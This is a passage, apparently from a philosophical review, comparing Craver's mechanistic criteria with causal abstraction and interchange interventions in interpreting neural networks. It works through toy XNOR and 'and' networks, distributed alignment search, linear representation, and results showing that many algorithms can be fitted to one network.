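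| Units mapped to B1 | IIA |
|---|---|
| H1 and H2 | 100% |
| H1 alone | 68.75% |
| K3 alone | 62.5% |
| A unit with no influence on the answer | 50% |

K3 scores lower than H1, even though K3 tracks B1 perfectly and H1 doesn't. A researcher who chose locations by how well a probe can read B1 from them would therefore prefer K3, which is further from the right answer than H1.

An exact abstraction fails for H1 even before anyone counts outputs. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, describes how to build the translation for an interchange analysis by running both models on each input and translating the network's activation into the algorithm's value. The paper notes that this breaks down, and the abstraction doesn't hold, if two inputs produce the same activation but different high-level values. H1 has this problem because it is 0 for both (0, 0) and (0, 1), which have different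 high-level values.

This doesn't make H1 any less a part of the mechanism. A finer algorithm could have one variable, P, that records whether A1 is larger than A2, and another, Q, that records whether A2 is larger than A1. B1 is 1 if P and Q are both 0. If we map P to H1 and Q to H2, every interchange intervention succeeds, including those that make both units 1. The low score therefore counts against the claim that H1 carries B1. Craver's tests don't evaluate claims about which variable a part carries, and he didn't design them to.

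### What the mapping says about content

Geiger and colleagues connect the mapping to a view of representation that is common in philosophy, on which an internal state has its content partly because of its causal role. They use three conditions for saying that a part R of a system represents a property P during a task:

- R carries information about P.
- The system uses that information to perform the task.
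- R can misrepresent P.

H1 and H2 together meet all of them for the property "the first pair matches". Their joint state shows whether the pair matches, and the later units depend on this in the way the circuit requires. If an experimenter sets both units to zero on (1, 0, 0, 0), the units misrepresent the first pair as matching, and the network gives the answer that would be correct if it did match.

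K3 carries the same information, and the network uses it for something, since K3 passes Craver's original bottom-up test. But setting K3 to 0 never makes the network misrepresent a mismatched first pair as matching, so the network doesn't use that information the way the circuit uses B1.

A mapping also adds a claim about what happens when several things change together. On the input (0, 1, 1, 1) the network answers 0. Setting H2 to 0 changes the answer to 1, while setting H1 to 1 leaves it at 0. These two results don't determine the answer when both changes are made, but the mapping does. H1 = 1 and H2 = 0 translate into B1 = 0, so the answer should stay at 0, and it does. Similarly, the mapping implies an answer when B1 comes from one source and B2 from another. Craver's clauses can be true of every part separately without implying anything about such combinations.

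### A unit with nothing to do

If we add to the network a unit U that copies X1 but has no outgoing weights, U passes the top-down test and fails the bottom-up one, as did the extra unit described earlier.

If we add U to B1's group, alongside H1 and H2, and let the translation ignore U's value, every intervention on the enlarged group has the same effect on the answer as before. The circuit is therefore still a constructive abstraction of the network, with an IIA of 100%. The definition in Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* requires the groups to be separate and non-empty, but not as small as possible.

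If we also remove U's incoming weight, U is always zero and fails both of Craver's tests, which makes it irrelevant under his separate condition for irrelevance. We can still put U in B1's group, B2's group or the leftover group, and no interchange intervention would distinguish these mappings.

The same freedom applies to units that do have an influence. K3 can join B1's group without lowering the score, because its source value is what H1 and H2 would have made it anyway. But it can't replace either of them. If H2 is missing from the group, the network gives the wrong answer for the base (0, 1, 0, 1) and the source (0, 0, 0, 0), on which every hidden unit is zero. The circuit's output should change from 1 to 0. In the network, H2 stays at 1, and K1 and K2 stay at 0 whether or not the group includes them. Only K1 and K2 can make the output unit positive, so the answer stays at 1. The base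 (1, 0, 0, 1) shows in the same way that H1 is necessary. So any working group for B1 that leaves H3 and H4 to B2 must contain both H1 and H2, and any other units in it are unnecessary.

A perfect score therefore shows that a group contains enough to carry the variable, but not that each member contributes. In trained networks, too, a group can carry a variable even if some of its members don't contribute.

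### A comparison that the output ignores

One could deal with the idle unit by removing it from the group. The circuit M*, from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, is harder to deal with because its idle variable does essential work in the mapping. M* has the same four binary inputs as the XNOR circuit, and then:

- D1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- D2 = XNOR(XNOR(A1, A2), XNOR(A3, A4))
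- C = D2

D2 computes the final answer directly from the four inputs, and C copies it. D1 compares the first pair, but neither C nor D2 depends on D1. No variable holds the result of comparing the second pair.

That result is still recoverable from D1 and D2 together:

| First pair | Second pair | D1 | D2 | XNOR(D1, D2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| matches | differs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
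| differs | matches | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| differs | differs | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is 1 exactly when the second pair matches, so we can re-describe M* with the variables B1 = D1 and B2 = XNOR(D1, D2), leaving the inputs and the output unchanged. This is a translation in the sense defined earlier, since each combination of D1 and D2 corresponds to exactly one combination of B1 and B2. B1 depends only on A1 and A2, and B2 depends only on A3 and A4. C, which was a copy of D2, is now XNOR(B1, B2), since that equals D2. These are the functions of the XNOR circuit, so the XNOR circuit is an abstraction of M* under translation.

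To see what this involves, consider setting B1 to 0. In the XNOR circuit, B2 would continue to compare the second pair, and C would be 1 when that pair differs. The corresponding operation on M* has to do two things:

1. Replace D1's function with the constant 0.
2. Replace D2's function with one that gives 1 when A3 and A4 differ and 0 when they match.

Geiger and colleagues' paper, as printed, instead replaces D1's function with the constant 1 and D2's with the XNOR of A3 and A4. That is the operation for setting B1 to 1. The slip doesn't affect the paper's argument, because both operations exist.

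On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), the correct operation changes D1, D2 and C from 1 to 0, just as setting B1 to 0 changes C from 1 to 0 in the XNOR circuit. But if an experimenter changes only D1, C stays at 1, so the intervention "on B1" affects C entirely through D2. The intervention must also account for earlier ones. If someone has already fixed B2 at 1, D2's new function must also be a constant, with the value 0. The definition therefore needs interventionals, which modify whatever function is currently in place.

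By Craver's tests, D1 resembles the increase in blood flow during a mental task. D1 changes with the input but doesn't affect the output. It also isn't on any causal path between the two, so Craver and colleagues wouldn't count it as a component of the mechanism for hierarchical equality.

Yet the abstraction depends on D1. Without it, M* has six binary variables and 2⁶ = 64 possible states. The XNOR circuit has seven binary variables and 128 states, and the definition requires each of these to be the translation of some low-level state, which is impossible with only 64 low-level states. It seems bad for a standard of explanation by parts to make the explanation depend on D1, which affects neither the output nor anything that influences it.

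Geiger and colleagues acknowledge the intuition that M* doesn't really implement the XNOR algorithm, but they attribute it to our sense of what makes a good explanation. They present abstraction under translation as a necessary condition for implementation, and are inclined to accept it as a full analysis, because it guarantees that someone could control the system in the terms of the algorithm. They accept that, as a consequence, the part of M* that represents "the two shapes are the same" has to be understood through an operation on the circuit and can be more abstract than any set of the circuit's states.

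Their example of a child learning hierarchical equality helps show what is missing. Suppose the child has succeeded with a pair of shapes followed by a pair of faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child uses the XNOR algorithm, we would expect the child to succeed with shapes followed by arrows, since the second comparison can take arrows in place of faces. A child who worked like M* would have no second comparison to reuse. The abstraction holds for both children on the original task, but it supports the prediction about arrows only for the child who uses XNOR.

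### Groups and their members

The idea that abstraction is stronger is still partly true. Suppose the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of a network, without any translation, and that changing the value of one of its variables, V, changes the algorithm's output on some input. Each value of V must have group activations that map to it. Setting the group to those activations must make the network match the algorithm, so the network's output must change as well. The group as a whole therefore passes Craver's bottom-up test. It also passes the top-down test if V and the output both change between some pair of inputs, because V can't change unless the group does.

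This argument applies to the group as a whole, and a group can pass even if one of its members does nothing. A large part can also pass Craver's criterion when some of it does nothing. For example, a region of a worm containing ALML and an unconnected cell would pass both tests, since an experimenter can silence or stimulate the region by acting on ALML. Craver's criterion can single out the idle cell only if someone first divides the region into smaller parts.

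In the other direction, passing Craver's tests doesn't guarantee a place in a mapping. K1 is 1 exactly when the first pair differs and the second matches. Setting it to 0 on (1, 0, 1, 1) changes the answer to 1, and setting it to 1 on (1, 1, 1, 1) changes the answer to 0. It meets the 2021 criterion as well as the original one, but the usual mapping of the XNOR circuit puts it in the leftover group. The verdicts compare as follows:

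| Part | Craver's original tests | Role in the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| H1 and H2 together | passes both | carries B1 |
| H1 alone | passes both | doesn't carry B1 |
| K1 | passes both | none |
| K3 | passes both | can join B1's group, but nothing requires it |
| Idle unit U, fed by X1 | passes only the top-down test | can join B1's group, but nothing requires it |
| D1 in M* | passes only the top-down test | needed to recover B1 and B2 |

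So neither criterion implies the other when we apply both to individual parts.

### Requiring both

One response is to require both standards, so that every low-level variable used in a mapping must also pass Craver's tests. This would exclude the idle unit and D1, but only if the tests apply to the original variables. In the translated circuit, B1 passes them because any intervention on it that keeps B2 fixed also changes D2.

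Testing variables one at a time would exclude too much. A circuit might store the result of the first comparison in three binary copies and use the majority value. Changing one copy would never affect the output, because the other two would still form a majority. Each copy would therefore fail the bottom-up test, even though the circuit relies on the three together. Baumgartner and Casini handle the same problem with kidneys by asking whether a part belongs to some minimal set. Similarly, a variable here would count if it belongs to a set whose joint change can alter the output, and no smaller set within it can. Any two of the three copies form such a set. The idle unit and D1 belong to none, because any set containing them would have the same effect without them.

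The amendment needs to restrict the values an experimenter may use. Suppose D1 could also take the value 2, which no input produces, and that C would be 0 whenever D1 was 2. D1 would then pass the bottom-up test, because setting it to 2 can change the output. It would still make no difference at its ordinary values, and the translation could leave out the value 2. In 2021, Craver and colleagues required that the activity in bottom-up experiments match the activity in top-down ones, which excludes this case. The older criterion allows it because it requires only *some* change.

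With these repairs, the combined standard gives sensible results for the idle unit, the three copies and M*. It would still not ensure that an explanation covers everything relevant, which is half of Craver's ideal. For example, K1 contributes to the answer, but the mapping leaves it out. Requiring every unit that passes Craver's tests to appear in some group would be too easy to satisfy, because putting K1 to K4 into C's group, along with the output unit, preserves the abstraction. K1 then appears in the mapping as part of what carries the final answer, but the explanation still omits that K1 detects a mismatch in the first pair only. Describing that requires a more detailed algorithm. A sufficiently detailed one always exists, since any network is an abstraction of itself, but the algorithm was meant to be simpler than the network.

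Combining the criteria also doesn't settle the dispute about constitution. The repaired standard relies on the 2021 version of Craver's criterion. In *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, Şerban (2026) grants that this version removes the incoherence in the original, but argues that it reduces constitutive relevance to causal mediation. If so, the additional tests on H1 and H2 give more evidence about how the input affects the answer through them. These tests can correct a mapping that includes idle parts, but they give someone who thinks constitution is a further, non-causal relation no more reason to think that H1 and H2 stand in it.

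## Distributed representations and the demand for localizable parts

In the thirteen-unit network, H1 and H2 carry only the result of the first comparison, because someone chose the weights that way. Training rarely separates variables this neatly, because networks tend to spread them over shared units. A mapping can handle this by describing a layer's activations in new coordinates, but then it is less clear that the mapping picks out parts of the network.

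### What mechanists want from a part

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described two strategies for finding mechanisms. Decomposition divides what a system does into simpler operations, and localization assigns those operations to the system's components. The XNOR circuit decomposes the hierarchical equality task into three comparisons, and mapping B1 to H1 and H2 localizes one of them.

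In *Explaining the Brain*, Craver gives criteria for separating real components from convenient fictions. A component should have a stable cluster of properties and be physiologically plausible, and researchers should be able to detect it by several independent methods and use it to intervene on other things. Millière and Buckner contrast explanations in terms of such components with descriptions that merely restate what a system does. This contrast matters here because a change of coordinates is, by itself, only a restatement.

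Connectionists, who modelled thought with neural networks in the 1980s, had already found that trained networks don't divide neatly into parts. As Geiger and colleagues recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues and Paul Smolensky argued in 1986 that these networks tend to encode information in shared, overlapping patterns. We can plot the state of a layer of n units as a point in n-dimensional space, with one axis for each unit. Smolensky proposed that concepts correspond to patterns across units, which are directions in this space, and that they become visible when we use axes that don't line up with the units.

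### A rotation by 20 degrees

A small network for logical "and" from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* shows how this can happen. It has two inputs and two hidden units:

- H1 = 0.94·X1 − 0.34·X2
- H2 = 0.34·X1 + 0.94·X2

The weights are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. The network outputs "true" if H1 + H2 is greater than 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1).

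The hypothesized algorithm copies the first input into V1 and the second into V2, then outputs "true" if both are 1. Suppose we map V1 to H1 and V2 to H2. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), copying V1 from the source into the base should change the answer to "true". But H1 is 0.60 on the source and H2 is 0.94 on the base, so the sum is 1.54 and the network answers "false". Under this mapping, the network matches the algorithm on 30 of the 32 possible single-unit swaps. The opposite mapping, with V1 mapped to H2, matches on only 22, so no mapping onto separate units is exact.

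Now describe the hidden layer with two new variables:

- Y1 = 0.94·H1 + 0.34·H2
- Y2 = −0.34·H1 + 0.94·H2

These formulas rotate the layer back by 20 degrees, so Y1 equals X1 and Y2 equals X2. To copy V1 from the source, we rotate both states, swap Y1 and rotate back:

| | H1, H2 | Y1, Y2 | H1 + H2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34, 0.94 | 0, 1 | 0.60 | false |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60, 1.28 | 1, 1 | 1.88 | true |
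| Base with the source's Y1 | 0.60, 1.28 | 1, 1 | 1.88 | true |

All 32 swaps now agree with the algorithm. Setting Y1 to 1 makes H1 equal to 0.94 − 0.34·X2 and H2 equal to 0.34 + 0.94·X2. Both units still depend on the second input, so the operation is an interventional rather than a hard intervention, which would fix each unit to a constant.

The example is easier than a real case. Its rotation only recovers the inputs, so every patched state also arises from some ordinary input, and patching succeeds because the network already answers those inputs correctly. A network that has to compute its intermediate variables is a harder test.

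The rotation is a translation. If τ is the one-to-one map from the old values to the new ones, and F gives the functions of the original model, the translated model's functions are

F*(v*) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v*)))

The translated model converts the new values back into the old ones, applies the old functions and converts the result into new values. Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* that the translated model is always an exact transformation of the original. An algorithm is an abstraction under translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of some translated version of that network. The definition depends on which class of translations is allowed, such as rotations or all linear maps. This choice matters because almost any algorithm fits almost any network if translations are unrestricted.

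### Learning the rotation

For a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it in the form of an orthogonal matrix, which changes coordinates without changing any lengths or angles. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many of the new coordinates each high-level variable gets. For each training example, DAS then:

1. runs the network on a base and one or more sources, and multiplies each set of activations in the layer by the matrix
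2. replaces the base's coordinates for the chosen variable with the source's
3. multiplies by the inverse matrix and runs the rest of the network
4. compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the matrix to reduce the error

The network's weights never change. The version that Wu and colleagues used on Alpaca also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

### Hierarchical equality in a trained network

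*Finding Alignments* tests the method on a three-layer ReLU network trained on hierarchical equality. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the network got every answer right, even for objects not in its training data. The experimenters compared three high-level models that all solve the task. The first computes both comparisons, the second computes only the comparison of the first pair, and the third stores the identity of the first object and does everything else in the final step.

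They also tried to map the variables onto units without a rotation. One attempt searched through groups of adjacent units. The other took the best rotation that DAS had found and replaced it with the closest mapping onto individual units. The table gives the best interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in each layer, where guessing would score about 0.50:

| High-level model and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
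|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons, DAS | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Both comparisons, closest mapping onto units | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Both comparisons, groups of adjacent units | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| First comparison only, DAS | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object, DAS | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The first layer therefore carries both comparisons, but the experimenters found no group of its units that does. They tested 32 of the roughly 600 million ways to choose 16 units out of 32. A scattered group might have done better, though the learned rotations moved most directions well away from the units' axes.

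The scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same data that DAS trained on. Overfitting is still unlikely to explain them, because a rotation of 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable parameters and the experimenters trained it on 640,000 examples. They also ran DAS on untrained networks. It couldn't raise the IIA in small ones, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, so a high score is weaker evidence in a very wide layer.

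The drop after layer 1 is harder to interpret. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* repeats the experiment with more flexible maps and finds that the differences between layers disappear. The low scores therefore show that a rotation can't isolate the two comparisons in later layers, but they don't establish that the network has merged the comparisons by layer 2 or lost the information.

In a follow-up test, the experimenters learned a second rotation inside the coordinates for the first comparison to check whether those coordinates also encode the identity of the first object. The score was about 0.50, so the network seems to encode the relation without storing that object alongside it.

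BERT gave a different result on a language task. The algorithm there needs to know whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". DAS found coordinates in layer 9 with an IIA of 1.00, but a second rotation could recover the identity of a word from them with an IIA of up to 0.98. What looked like a representation of the relation was a pair of words from which later layers could work the relation out. (The scores printed for groups of adjacent units in BERT are identical to those for hierarchical equality in all nine entries, which looks like a copying error. The closest mapping onto units scored about 0.50.)

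### Whether a direction is a part

One reason to count directions as parts is that later units respond to them. Each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activations, which measures how far the layer's state lies along the direction its weights define. Directions also meet Craver's conditions fairly well. A direction stays the same as long as the weights do, both probes and swaps can detect it, and experimenters can use it to control the output. They can also set one rotated coordinate without changing the others. If causal explanation is about manipulation and control, these properties seem sufficient for a direction to count as a part.

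But units differ from other choices of coordinates because ReLU acts on each unit separately. It turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The privileged bases hypothesis is that networks encode information in individual units for this kind of reason. Most of the evidence is indirect, such as unusually large activations in particular units. As a direct example, Andrej Karpathy showed in 2015 that a single unit in a language model could carry meaningful information. A more recent one is the 28 units that do most of the addition in one layer of Llama.

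Another problem is that even a layer of two units has infinitely many directions, all equally stable. DAS selects among them using the predictions of the hypothesized algorithm, so when it succeeds, it hasn't identified the part independently of the hypothesis. Testing the direction on new inputs reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, since the new inputs may resemble the old ones.

The most basic objection is that Y1 and Y2 are in the same place, since both involve the same two units. Baumgartner and Casini require components to be spatiotemporal parts of the phenomenon, and on a strict reading two coordinates of one layer don't qualify as two parts. Similarly, a pilot can change an aircraft's eastward speed without changing its northward speed, but nobody thinks these speeds are parts of the aircraft.

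It seems better to treat the group of units as the part and its variation along a direction as one of its activities. Craver's criterion is about the activities of parts, and one part can have several. A kidney, for example, regulates the concentration of the blood and also releases a hormone that stimulates the production of red blood cells. On this view, the trained network's first layer is one part with two activities, one for each comparison. We can still decompose the network into parts, but we can localize the two comparisons only to the layer, not to different places within it. Anyone who insists that each comparison have its own place must accept that the network has no separate parts for them, even though an experimenter can control them separately.

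### What carries the content

A direction could also matter to an explanation because it represents something. Jacqueline Harding proposed the three conditions on representation from the previous section in *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) pairs each condition with a kind of evidence:

- **Information:** a probe can predict the property from the activations.
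- **Use:** the network does worse when an intervention reduces the information about the property.
- **Misrepresentation:** the network does better when an intervention moves what the probe predicts closer to the truth.

The three conditions apply to patterns of activation, so *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts any pattern that meets all of them as a representation. A direction can therefore qualify even if no units are dedicated to it.

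Single units can also meet Harding's conditions. In the "and" network, H1 is above 0.3 exactly when the first input is 1, so a probe can read the first input from H1 perfectly. Setting H1 to its average makes the network wrong on (1, 1). Copying H1 from (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1) changes the answer to "true", which would be correct if the first input were 1. H1 seems to meet all three conditions, even though the mapping from V1 to H1 is not exact. Harding's conditions therefore don't favour the direction over the unit, but the exact match under interchange interventions does.

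*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that these conditions only establish what a system represents for a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. The objection also applies to DAS, which learns a direction on one task. The paper also proposes dropping the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. Another difficulty with that condition is that if a network makes a mistake on one input, a more complicated algorithm with the mistake built in will fit the network better, and under that algorithm nothing is misrepresented. As Geiger and colleagues point out, calling the mistake a misrepresentation means giving priority to the simpler, less accurate algorithm.

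Geiger and colleagues also discuss the vehicle of a representation, the thing that has the content. The philosopher Nicholas Shea suggested in 2007 that a vehicle could be a set of points in the space of activations. This works well for Y1, because the points with Y1 = 1 form a line. It doesn't work for the circuit M*, where they identify the vehicle with an operation on the circuit. On their account, M* represents the first two shapes as the same if performing the operation for "same" would leave its behaviour unchanged.

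Applying this criterion requires comparing the activations as well as the output. On the input (0, 0), setting Y1 to 1 in the "and" network leaves the answer at "false", but the network doesn't represent the first input as 1. The operation changes the activations from (0, 0) to (0.94, 0.34), so it doesn't leave the network as it was. The states that the operation leaves unchanged are exactly the points on Shea's line. The two views therefore agree for rotations, and talk of operations adds little. It becomes important only for more complicated translations, where it also moves furthest from what mechanists mean by a part.

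### How far linear encoding holds

Whether researchers need those translations depends on how networks encode information. The linear representation hypothesis holds that they encode it in linear subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts), which a rotation can isolate. This is somewhat plausible because each unit starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so later units can easily use linearly encoded information. But networks also apply non-linear functions, so they may not encode all of their information this way.

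Geiger and colleagues list studies that found linear encodings of variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and other tasks. These studies assumed that a linear map would find the variable if it was there. Their successes show that linear encoding is common, but not how many non-linear variables the same methods missed.

The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks represent each symbol as a vector whose direction encodes which symbol it is and whose order of magnitude encodes its position. If a symbol appears twice, both occurrences lie on the same line, so no rotation can separate them.

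Other apparent counterexamples are less clear. Li and colleagues (2023) found a non-linear representation of the board in a network trained on the game Othello. Nanda and colleagues then found a linear one by labelling each disc as the current player's or the opponent's rather than black or white. Whether an encoding counts as linear can therefore depend on which high-level variable the researcher looks for.

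*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites strong evidence that some concepts have non-linear encodings, while Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. These claims are compatible because a network can encode a concept without using it as a causal variable, and because some of the evidence comes from small networks. Both works also cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who found features in language models that need more than one dimension. Such features are evidence against the idea that every variable is a single direction, but a rotation can still isolate a plane. Geiger and colleagues expect that researchers will also have to deal with more complex shapes, and cite two studies from 2026 on the shapes that representations naturally take.

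A convincing counterexample in a language model would be a variable that no rotation can isolate but some non-linear map can. The map would have to work on new inputs and new combinations of variables, and maps of the same kind would have to fail on untrained networks. Otherwise, the map itself might be doing the computation.

Generalization could also show whether a network uses a direction or whether the direction is only a product of the researcher's fit. Suppose DAS learns a direction for "the second pair matches" from faces, and the network also handles arrows. If the direction is part of a general method, copying the value along it from one arrow input to another should have the predicted effect without further training. Geiger and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues (2025), using only linear translations, located variables that helped predict a model's behavior on variants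 of a task, including when other ways of predicting could fail. If a direction supports such predictions, there is good reason to use it in an explanation, even if it has no separate location in the network.

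## How many algorithms can be mapped onto one network

Finding a mapping from an algorithm onto a network is weak evidence if researchers could have found an equally good mapping for any other algorithm. They could, at least in principle, do this with flexible enough translations, and in some networks they could do it without translations.

### Rocks and automata

Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone raised it about neural networks. As Geiger and colleagues recount, early theories held that a physical system implements a computation if the system's states can be mapped to the computation's states so that its transitions follow the computation's. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) objected that such mappings are so easy to construct that implementation becomes trivial.

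Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through four temperatures in four seconds, and a simple machine alternates between two states, P and Q. If we map the first and third temperatures to P and the second and fourth to Q, the rock goes through P, Q, P, Q, as the machine does. With other mappings, the rock would match any other four-step sequence.

This mapping covers only what the rock actually did, not what would have happened if something had interfered halfway. In 1996 David Chalmers proposed a stricter account, using automata whose state is a list of components. To implement one, a system needs a separate part for each component, and the causal relations between the parts have to match the automaton's rules. For the XNOR circuit, a rock would need one part for B1, another for B2, and a third that responded correctly to every combination of the two, and ordinary rocks have no such set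 of parts.

Constructive abstraction makes similar demands, since it requires separate groups of variables and agreement under interventions. Abstraction under translation lets researchers re-describe the network before they form the groups, so the triviality arguments apply again despite these demands.

### A theorem about flexible maps

Denis Sutter and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction under translation of any network that solves it. The translation, which they call an alignment map, can be any one-to-one map of each layer's activations. The two models have to agree under interchange interventions, including those that combine values from several sources. The assumptions are:

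- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images of a fixed size satisfy this.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, there are some activations that lead to each possible output, without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
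- The network gives the correct output for every input.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a small case. Take a task with sixteen inputs, numbered 1 to 16, and an algorithm with one intermediate variable V. Suppose a layer of the network has two units and satisfies the assumptions. We can build the map as follows:

1. Re-describe the layer so that each of the two new coordinates contains the number of the input. Input 5 becomes (5, 5) and input 12 becomes (12, 12). This is possible because each input has its own activations.
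2. Let the first coordinate carry V. The number 12 then translates into whatever value V has on input 12.
3. Copy V from source 12 into base 5. The coordinates are now (12, 5), which no input produces.
4. Work out the algorithm's output on input 5 when V has its value from input 12. Suppose it is "true".
5. Find some activations that make the network output "true" and that the map hasn't used yet, and let (12, 5) stand for them.

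There are 256 pairs of a base and a source. In sixteen of them the base and source are the same, and the network already gives the right answer. The other 240 are supposed to test the hypothesis, but whoever builds the map can fill in all of their answers in advance. There are always enough unused activations to do this, because small enough changes to a layer's activations don't change the output. Each output therefore has a whole region of activations that lead to it, while the inputs and swaps use only countably many points. Sutter and colleagues extend the construction to any number of variables by going through the network layer by layer and keeping the earlier information in the spare coordinates.

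The map therefore works as a table of the algorithm's answers. A rotation can't store such a table because it has few adjustable numbers, and choosing where it sends some activations determines where it sends the rest.

The second assumption matters because, when a network loses information, there may be algorithms that no map can fit to it. In the thirteen-unit network, the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both leave every hidden unit at zero. In the regrouped circuit, the comparison of A1 with A3 must be 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. No map can recover this difference from identical activations, so the regrouped circuit is not an abstraction of this network under any map of its hidden layers.

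Larger networks may not lose information this way. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely satisfy the second assumption before training, if their weights and activations are real numbers. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a trained hierarchical equality network and found no two with the same hidden activations.

The proof requires one coordinate to distinguish all possible texts. But computers store numbers with finite precision, and a 32-bit number has at most about 4.3 billion possible values, which is too few. The theorem is therefore about idealized networks, and experiments are needed to find out whether flexible maps cause trouble in practice.

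### Fitting algorithms to random networks

Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds of map. For the simplest, they left the units as they were and searched for suitable groups. The second was the linear map used in DAS. The third was a reversible neural network, which is one-to-one because each of its steps has an inverse. They could make it more flexible by adding layers or units. They scored each map on data they hadn't used to train it.

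On a network trained on the hierarchical equality task, the reversible maps brought IIA close to 100% in every layer for the two algorithms that compare pairs. On a network with random weights, the most flexible map still scored over 80% for the algorithm with both comparisons. The scores of simpler maps rose gradually as the network trained.

A third algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the reversible network was too small to learn the map it needed. The network reached over 99% accuracy on its training data when trained on 1,000 examples, but no more than 55% when trained on 1.28 million. Geiger and colleagues describe the maps in these experiments as strikingly difficult to find, which is true for this algorithm but not for the other two.

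The language model results are more worrying. The task, indirect object identification, is to complete prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana", the person who isn't giving. The hypothesized algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then outputs the other name.

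Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million models learned the task. With a flexible map, however, the researchers got an IIA of 100% on randomly initialized models of every size. They could also fit the algorithm to the trained 31-million and 70-million models, which can't do the task, though less accurately than before training.

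For the largest model, they followed the scores through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000:

| Map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | near-perfect throughout, including before training |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | mostly high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | perfect only later in training |
| Linear | close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

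A random model has not learned to track who gives what to whom, so the map must have learned the task. It can do this because the activations still contain the prompt, from which the map can compute the right name and then choose activations that make the model produce it. The scores are for test prompts, so the map did not simply memorize a table of answers, as the map in the proof does.

Using the same prompt as both base and source rules out the random models. The swap then changes nothing, so reversing the map restores the original activations, and the model gives its usual answer, which is often wrong. A score of 100% can therefore only describe swaps between different prompts, and the algorithm isn't an exact abstraction of the model. Sutter and colleagues accept this, which is why their theorem assumes that the network solves the task. The check doesn't help with a trained network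 that answers correctly.

### Many explanations of a six-unit network

Even without flexible maps, one network can fit several algorithms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ. They then searched for groups of units that could carry the variables of two algorithms:

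- Check whether at least one input is 1 and whether at least one input is 0. Output 1 if both are true.
- Check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second input is 1. Output 1 if either is true.

Both algorithms had mappings with an IIA of 100%. There were 159 in total, even after Méloux and colleagues excluded those that weren't minimal by their definition.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with parts of the network instead of algorithms. They found 85 circuits, sub-networks that still compute XOR with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label its units as logic gates that were consistent with the units' activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

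Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These numbers make the disagreement look larger than it is. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they locate the same algorithm in different places, so adding K3 to B1's group in the thirteen-unit network could produce a rival explanation even though both versions describe the same comparison. The labelled circuits also didn't have to pass interchange interventions. But two different algorithms did pass them, so there is real ambiguity about how the network computes XOR.

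The simplicity of XOR may be part of the reason. Apart from a little random noise, it has only four inputs, and so only sixteen pairs of a base and a source. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly, although it stopped falling after four gates. A more complex task would probably rule out more algorithms, but nobody has shown that it would leave just one.

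Méloux and colleagues leave open whether explanations need to be unique. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different things but make the same predictions. This comparison is reassuring only if the competing algorithms agree in every case that matters. Two algorithms can agree on one task and lead us to expect different behaviour on another, as in the example of the two imaginary children and the arrows.

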